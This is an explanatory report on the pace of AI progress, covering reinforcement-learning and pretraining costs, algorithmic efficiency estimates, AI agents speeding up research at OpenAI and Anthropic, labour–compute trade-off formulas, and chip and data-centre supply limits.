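Early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started by spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning costs 5% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total cost of training by 43%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, indicated that the two costs had become equal with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that developers could not afford to repeat the increase that had produced the first reasoning models.

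He also objected that much of the benefit comes from longer reasoning, which adds a cost to every use. A developer that spends $100 million on better pretraining pays once, however many questions the model answers. If longer reasoning instead adds 10 cents to each answer, the extra cost reaches $100 million after a billion answers and keeps rising with further use.

The arithmetic in Ord's argument about training costs is sound, but his exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 is poorly supported. It comes from one model and one exam, and OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their compute axes. Another model, better training problems or a different algorithm could give a very different rate.

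The cost of using reasoning models has since fallen quickly. In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the puzzles at $11.64 per task. It had estimated that o3's most expensive run, a year earlier, cost about $4,500 per task for a slightly lower score. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, a capability that is 100 times too expensive to be useful becomes affordable in about two to three years. Falling prices answer Ord's complaint about existing levels of ability, but new levels are still expensive at first.

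Progress also continued after reinforcement learning became expensive, partly because developers returned to pretraining. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, and Anthropic's fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Ord's view that further reinforcement learning was no longer worth its cost would explain the return to pretraining, but the discovery of better ways to pretrain would explain it equally well.

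The two stages also depend on each other. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and later training as the way the model gains access to it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, similarly argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If they are right, reinforcement learning will eventually exhaust the abilities it can draw from an unchanged base model, and each improvement in pretraining will add more. A developer could then alternate between the stages for a long time, although with diminishing returns in each.

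### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Better methods are the other way to escape diminishing returns. Estimates of their yearly contribution differ widely, mainly because researchers measure different things. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues compared capability scores with training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues collected several other estimates, including one by Gundlach and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and one by Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

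| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining of small models | 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining at the frontier | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All of training | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability on combined benchmarks | 6× |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10× |

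The estimates for pretraining alone are the lowest, which makes sense because they leave out reinforcement learning, which has added a lot of capability for relatively little training compute. The higher estimates depend more on guesses, since developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the model. Earlier work had estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested the main innovations on small models and added published results for others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They then repeated some of the tests at increasing scale and found that the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, grew with compute. After allowing for this, they could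 explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size and the amount of training text was also important, and it too matters more in larger runs.

This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency has risen mostly through many small improvements. The disagreement matters for forecasts because many small improvements would make future progress fairly steady. If most of the gains came from a few large improvements, progress could slow for years until someone finds the next one. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues are stronger evidence for the period up to 2023, but they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning or the methods developers have used since.

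Some improvements also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, so engineers can at most double its speed. Other methods have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. The team also calculates that matching the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took 700 times less compute by 2026, an average gain of about 2.6× a year.

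### Frontier models under 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan's remarks on 4 December 2026 indicate how much methods now matter. He said that runs below 10²⁶ operations produced most of Anthropic's 2026 models and some that advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reported. He added that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even with no limits on its research. McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

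McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN's post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶.

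Such a run would cost roughly a third of one percent of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour would complete 10²⁶ operations for about $140 million. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at close to $40 billion a year.

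Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test ideas, generate synthetic data and try out reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by You that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

### If compute growth falls

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar and investment in them grows about 2.5-fold. If investment stopped growing but chips kept improving, a gain in effective compute that used to take twelve months would take as long as the table shows, under different assumptions about algorithmic efficiency.

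| Efficiency gain per year before | Efficiency gain per year after | Time needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 19 months |
| 6× | 6× | 17 months |
| 6× | 3× | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.5× | 46 months |

If efficiency kept growing as before, the slowdown would be moderate, or slightly milder with the higher estimate of efficiency. If efficiency growth also fell, the slowdown could be severe. The last row uses the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, which is probably too pessimistic because developers would keep doing the large training runs they can already afford.

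Efficiency growth could fall if training runs stop getting larger, because some methods help much only in larger runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. It might save 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer whose runs stopped growing at 10²⁵ would keep the fourfold gain but get little from any new method that needed 10²⁸. Davidson expects the overall effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure their efficiency every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements and inflate the result.

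A shortage of compute for experiments looks like the greater danger. A single frontier run is such a small part of Anthropic's spending that the company could afford such runs even if its budget stopped growing. But it would have less room to run more and larger experiments, which is how it finds the methods that have kept its training runs small. The effect on progress would take time to appear, because developers would first use the methods they had already discovered. The effect would be weaker if researchers learned to get more from each experiment, or if AI systems took over enough of the research to find new methods with the same chips.

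## AI systems doing AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to look for better training methods, which creates a feedback loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter training data. An AI agent, a model that does tasks on its own by operating a computer, writes the code to test it, starts the experiment and watches for faults. If the idea works, the researcher adds it to the company's training method. Enough of these improvements let the company train a more capable model with the same compute. The new model writes better code and handles longer tasks, so the next round of research takes less time.

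The feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems can weaken in two ways. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Experiments also need chips, and an agent that writes code ten times as fast does not make experiments run ten times as fast. A company with ten times as many ideas but only twice as much research compute has to leave most of the ideas untested.

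### What agents can do unaided

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

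Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October without further help, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing complex inference code.

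The time saved by giving a research task to an AI agent depends on how long people spend checking the results. For example, if a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, a successful attempt saves two hours and 45 minutes. If the attempt fails and none of it is usable, the person still has to do the task, and the checking adds 15 minutes.

| Tasks the agent completes | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
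|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 h 34 min | 1.2× |
| 46% | 1 h 52 min | 1.6× |
| 79% | 53 min | 3.4× |
| 95% | 24 min | 7.5× |

On these assumptions, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% saves less time than it might seem, and the largest speed-ups come only once failures are rare. The example covers only the tasks that researchers hand over to AI systems. The time they spend choosing a research question or waiting for an experiment stays the same.

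OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare over time because the researchers choose the tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks suit agents. OpenAI cautioned in September that the pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

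The agents use a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. List prices probably exceed OpenAI's own costs, but the chips that run the agents cannot serve customers or run experiments at the same time. A developer that replaces human labour with AI labour therefore still depends on its supply of chips.

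### The labour and compute formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a simple formula for how labour and compute combine. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula gives changes in the rate, not the rate itself. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate.

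In this formula, doubling labour means that everyone at the company does everything twice as fast, including thinking, writing and holding meetings. Hiring twice as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others are finished.

If research compute stays fixed, a company that wants to double its software progress must increase its labour by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If the company instead loses half its research compute and wants to keep its old pace, it must increase its labour by a factor of 2^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.8.

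Greenblatt isn't sure about the exponents. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. Doubling software progress would take 2.7 times the labour with the first pair of exponents and 10 times with the second. Making up for the loss of half the compute would take 1.3 times the labour with the first pair and 5 times with the second.

Overall AI progress is harder to speed up than software progress, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to more training compute. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and training compute grows as before, overall progress doubles:

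2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2

By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes about 5.3 times the labour. Anthropic suggested a much higher figure when it described its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thought that 40 times the labour would much more than double the pace of progress, unless the staff survey was measuring something vaguer than labour as he defines it.

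### If labour is a poor substitute for compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Researchers can partly do this by fixing bugs before an experiment starts, stopping bad experiments early or testing ideas on smaller models. But the benefits of some methods appear only in large runs, and even unlimited extra labour may not be able to replace those runs.

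Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as frames and wheels are in making bicycles. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of one. A more general formula allows other values:

software progress ∝ (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × research compute^r)^(1/r)

Here r = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Both inputs start at one. The table uses Greenblatt's weights and varies only the elasticity.

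| Elasticity | Labour needed to double progress with compute fixed | Labour needed to offset half the compute | Largest speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3.0× | 1.5× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.5× | 1.8× | No limit |
| 0.7 | 4.3× | 2.2× | 6.4× |
| 0.5 | 11× | 5.5× | 2.2× |
| 0.4 | Impossible | Impossible | 1.7× |

The exact elasticity hardly matters above one, but below one, small differences change the result greatly. At 0.5, a company needs 11 times the labour to double its software progress, while at 0.4 even unlimited labour would not double it.

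In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the spending and staffing of four leading developers to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. Their two models gave opposite answers. The first put the elasticity at about 2.6, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. The second put it close to zero, because it allowed for frontier models growing larger, so that realistic experiments need more compute every year. Four companies provide little data, and their staffing and deals with cloud companies changed greatly over the period. The results are therefore less useful for estimating the true elasticity than for showing that it matters how many useful experiments researchers can do at small scale.

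### How much faster researchers work

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the labour speed-up at Anthropic from how much code its staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In a simple model, their total output then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

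The overall gain is roughly the same whether coding is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would move time from coding to their other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding much more than eight times as fast. If it is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and each hour of coding would have improved less. This concerns only how researchers divide their own time, and does not show how well their labour can replace compute.

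The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is the quality of the code. AI may write more lines for the same function, and researchers may use it to build things they would never have thought worth the effort. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task. Kwa's estimate falls to about two after correcting for a factor of 1.83 and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than routine code. He settled on roughly 2.5, which by Greenblatt's formula would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast.

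Staff estimates of their own productivity vary much more. Greenblatt's best guess at the time of Mythos Preview was a labour speed-up of 1.55 times, far below the fourfold gain that staff reported in Anthropic's survey. By November 2026, some Anthropic staff informally put their gain from internal models at about 12-fold. Such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI helps. In METR's experiment, which used early 2025 models, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools may explain part of that error, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice.

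### The dispute over Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI had contributed about 80% of the increase. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

AI can speed up AI progress without running the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The size of the speed-up surprised some people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is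 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

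The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

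#### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

If AI had doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated this speed-up in three steps. Training compute had not grown faster than before, so the extra progress had to come from better methods arriving about 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the labour speed-up is the square of this figure, or about 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, which raised the estimate to around 10 times.

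Cotra noted that this estimate was close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but called it very uncertain. Squaring makes the estimate sensitive to small changes. If methods improved 1.5 times as fast, the labour speed-up before the final step would be only 2.25-fold. The estimate also depends on METR's attribution to AI, so it isn't separate evidence for that attribution. Cotra added that if faster researchers build models that speed them up further, a naive projection reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

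#### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR had given AI too much of the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute could still have grown faster. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. If it increases research compute as much as AI increases labour, the credit splits 55 to 45 under Greenblatt's formula.

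Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and reassigns the other 36 to research compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained. One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed said that the work was now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same, but a developer has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less research compute, and AI's share of the credit is larger. By Tadepalli's figures, that share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but this would bring AI's share back to 80% only if the company had made less than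 a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

Tadepalli's argument shows what a well-run company would do, but testing it requires data on what Anthropic did. If research always received the same share of the company's compute spending, and the total grew steadily at the fourfold yearly rate that You estimates, research compute was already growing fourfold a year before October 2025. That growth was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress, so it cannot explain a faster pace afterward. For Tadepalli's explanation to hold, research must have received a larger share or the total must have begun to grow faster. Anthropic has proposed compute allocation as a public measure of the pace of development, and figures for research compute going back to early 2025 would largely settle whether either change happened.

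Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the compute. AI could then have caused 80% of the acceleration even though extra experiments produced nearly half of that gain.

The division of credit matters more for predicting what happens if compute becomes scarce. Suppose that AI makes labour four times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress becomes four times as fast if research compute also grows fourfold, but only 2.1 times as fast if compute stays fixed. Anthropic's researchers would also have needed less help from AI to produce the observed acceleration if their compute had grown with their productivity. Doubling the pace of overall progress would then take a labour speed-up of about 2.5 times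 instead of 5.3. The lower figure is much closer to Kwa's estimate than to Cotra's.

#### What the acceleration implies about bottlenecks

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew a more limited conclusion than Cotra. He thinks only labour growth, not compute growth, had accelerated at Anthropic. In that case, progress could not have doubled if compute were a strict bottleneck. The elasticity table supports this, because doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, and labour alone can make it at most 2.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5.

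If Tadepalli is right about research compute, this evidence against bottlenecks is much weaker. It would also be weaker if Anthropic's true acceleration were nearer 1.3 than 2. Davidson himself thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, particularly if many new methods work only in training runs larger than today's. He also attributes some recent progress to reinforcement learning, which produced more improvement for the same research effort.

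### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that continues on its own. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. They think fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down as ideas became harder to find.

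Their basic model tracks how a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the amount of new efficiency that researchers add each year. Part of the effect is direct, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. The rest comes through AI, because better methods produce more capable models, which help to find better methods. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises over time, and if they add up to less, it falls.

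Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% rise in efficiency directly increases yearly discoveries by 0.6%. It also raises model capability by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in capability increases yearly discoveries by 0.6%. The effect through AI is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3%, so the total is 0.9%. Because this is below 1%, growth gradually slows. If models became more useful to researchers, so that each 1% rise in capability increased discoveries by 1% instead of 0.6%, the total would be 1.1% and growth would speed up. A fairly small improvement in models' research ability can therefore change whether growth slows or speeds up in the long run.

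Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched. The index has recently risen 14 points a year. At that rate, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by 3.3 each year, while a 15% gain would multiply it by about seven.

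The 9% estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it shares the weaknesses of Anthropic's staff surveys. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the loop was probably not sustaining itself, but do not rule out that it soon could.

The evidence for a future acceleration is that AI is becoming more useful in research. Surveys and benchmarks show models getting better at finding algorithmic improvements, and each further gain in capability seems to raise productivity by more than the last. OpenAI's later data on research tasks support this. There could also be a second feedback loop through the economy, in which a successful AI industry finances more chips and data, relieving some bottlenecks.

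The historical evidence points against a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and past studies of software and AI algorithms also found that discoveries alone did not sustain acceleration. AI agents could also remain poor at some parts of research, such as judging which ideas are promising, and human researchers would then limit the pace. Or models could improve quickly at optimising AI code and benchmark scores but much more slowly at other valuable work. Any of these limits could end an acceleration even after it had begun to sustain itself.

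Better data would narrow these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outside estimates are a poor substitute, even for efficiency growth. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change the results nearly tenfold.

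The other main argument against a lasting acceleration concerns compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that electricity, capital or the size of the economy could limit further growth. Greenblatt's formula implies that if research compute had been tripling every year and then stopped growing, labour would have to multiply by an extra factor of about 2.5 each year to make up for it.

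## Chips, data centres and the time it takes to build them

Research compute can grow only if factories make enough chips and builders put up enough data centres to run them. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies most often ran short of electricity. In 2026, chip manufacturing became the tightest limit, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a research institute in Washington. Supply was still growing about 2.5× a year, but AI companies wanted more.

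### Where supply ran short

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. TSMC prints circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. It then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that calculate. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies so that data reaches the logic dies fast enough. TSMC joins logic and memory on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. Other manufacturers mount the finished chips in servers, which cloud companies install in data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

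Packaging was the slowest step in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC then expanded that capacity, and HBM became the main shortage. HBM ran short partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

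Making HBM also reduces the supply of ordinary memory, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

The supply of logic wafers tightened next. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers bought over 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its most advanced logic capacity. They could therefore get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. This became harder as new AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced manufacturing methods. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025, but since late 2025 it has used 100% or more, partly by delaying maintenance.

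Public evidence does not show whether memory or 3-nanometre logic was the tighter limit in 2026. The answer probably differed between companies because they hold different supply contracts. Packaging also still mattered, and reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

### Why the factories were not ready

TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although spending on AI chips was already surging. They had recently lost money by building factories for demand that turned out not to exist, because customers had ordered the same chips twice during the pandemic to be sure of getting them. Similar cycles of overbuilding have cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so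 lower investment in 2023 and 2024 limited the supply of chips in 2026.

These companies are now expanding quickly. TSMC had nearly 25 building projects under way in October 2026 and planned to invest $60–64 billion that year, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its earnings call. It has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

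TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October the gap was still large, and he could no longer tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

SK Hynix warned in October that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). This forecast deserves some caution because memory makers benefit when customers expect scarcity. The company's contracts are better evidence, since long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But even these could overstate how much memory buyers need if they are again ordering more than they will use.

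TSMC's growth points to another limit. Its revenue was on course to rise 44% in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*), much slower than the growth in AI computing power. Better chip designs explain part of the difference. Another part comes from AI chip designers taking wafers that would once have gone into phones. They can do that only until they hold most of the advanced capacity. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, already brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter.

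### Servers and buildings

Finished chips can reach customers quickly if a building is ready. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. But servers also need other parts, and some of these, including ordinary memory, are scarce. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it could not buy new servers as fast as its demand was growing.

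Building a data centre takes much longer than installing the chips. A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days. Larger sites often open in phases, so the first buildings can start running while the rest are being built. Data centres also need a grid connection, which can cause further delays.

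So far, long construction times have not stopped the largest sites from growing. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. One recent record holder, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion.

### The argument from lead times

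In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this kind of growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. They estimated lead times for investments of different sizes, from the decision to invest until the compute is ready to use.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
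| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment grows about 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, from the first row to the last, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Edelman and Ho used this to derive the rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly one year to the lead time.

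Longer lead times slow growth only if investors wait for results, and Edelman and Ho expected them to. Nobody knows how much money a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors would rather fund a smaller increase and see what customers pay for the resulting models before deciding on the next. Each round of investment then lasts at least as long as construction, and the rounds get longer as the projects get bigger.

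OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace, the company would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho put the date at around 2035 after accounting for lengthening lead times.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 5.3 increases of 2.2×. If the first of these takes a year and each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the wait, each 2.2× increase takes about four months longer than the last. The result depends heavily on how much time a tenfold increase adds.

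| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Date of the trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Early 2032 |
| 8 months | Mid-2033 |
| 12 months | Late 2034 |

Edelman and Ho are unsure of this number. Their projection uses a year, but they suggest that the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months". They also list ways the slowdown could be milder. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Better tests of a model's economic value would let investors decide without waiting for it to reach customers. A developer can keep increasing its training compute for a year or two by moving chips from other work. However, Edelman and Ho may have missed bottlenecks that would make the slowdown worse, such as the time needed to train enough skilled workers.

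### Growth since the prediction

OpenAI's compute growth has not slowed since then. The company spent a reported $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Growth of 2.2× would have taken that to about $35 billion in 2026, but OpenAI committed to about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity worldwide has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

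The part of the argument about investors has held up worst. Customers committed to the next stage before the previous one had paid off. They signed memory contracts two years ahead, and some reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to go in them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its investors could see demand for more compute before new data centres opened.

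But one year is a weak test, because in the simple calculation above the first increase takes a year whether or not lead times grow, and most of the delay comes after 2028. The chip shortage also supports the physical half of the argument, since factories could not respond within a year however much their customers offered. It does not show whether investors will keep paying for projects years before the returns arrive.

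### How a developer can outgrow world supply

A developer does not need the world's chip production to grow as fast as its own compute, provided that it can take a larger share. The share after t years is

share = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)^t

where both growth figures are yearly multiples. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, while the world had 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on how long buyers took to install them.

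Suppose a developer starts at 12.5% and grows 1.5 times as fast as the world. Its share reaches about 19% after one year, 28% after two and 42% after three. It passes 50% after about 3.4 years:

ln(50 ÷ 12.5) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 3.4

If world compute grows 2.5× a year, a developer whose share of it grows 1.5× a year increases its own compute 3.75× a year. Once that share stops rising, the developer's compute can grow only 2.5× a year, and a tenfold increase takes 30 months instead of 21, even though world supply is growing as fast as before.

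The real limit could come sooner, because several developers are trying to do this at once and their shares cannot add up to more than 100%. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and grow a third faster than the world, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five.

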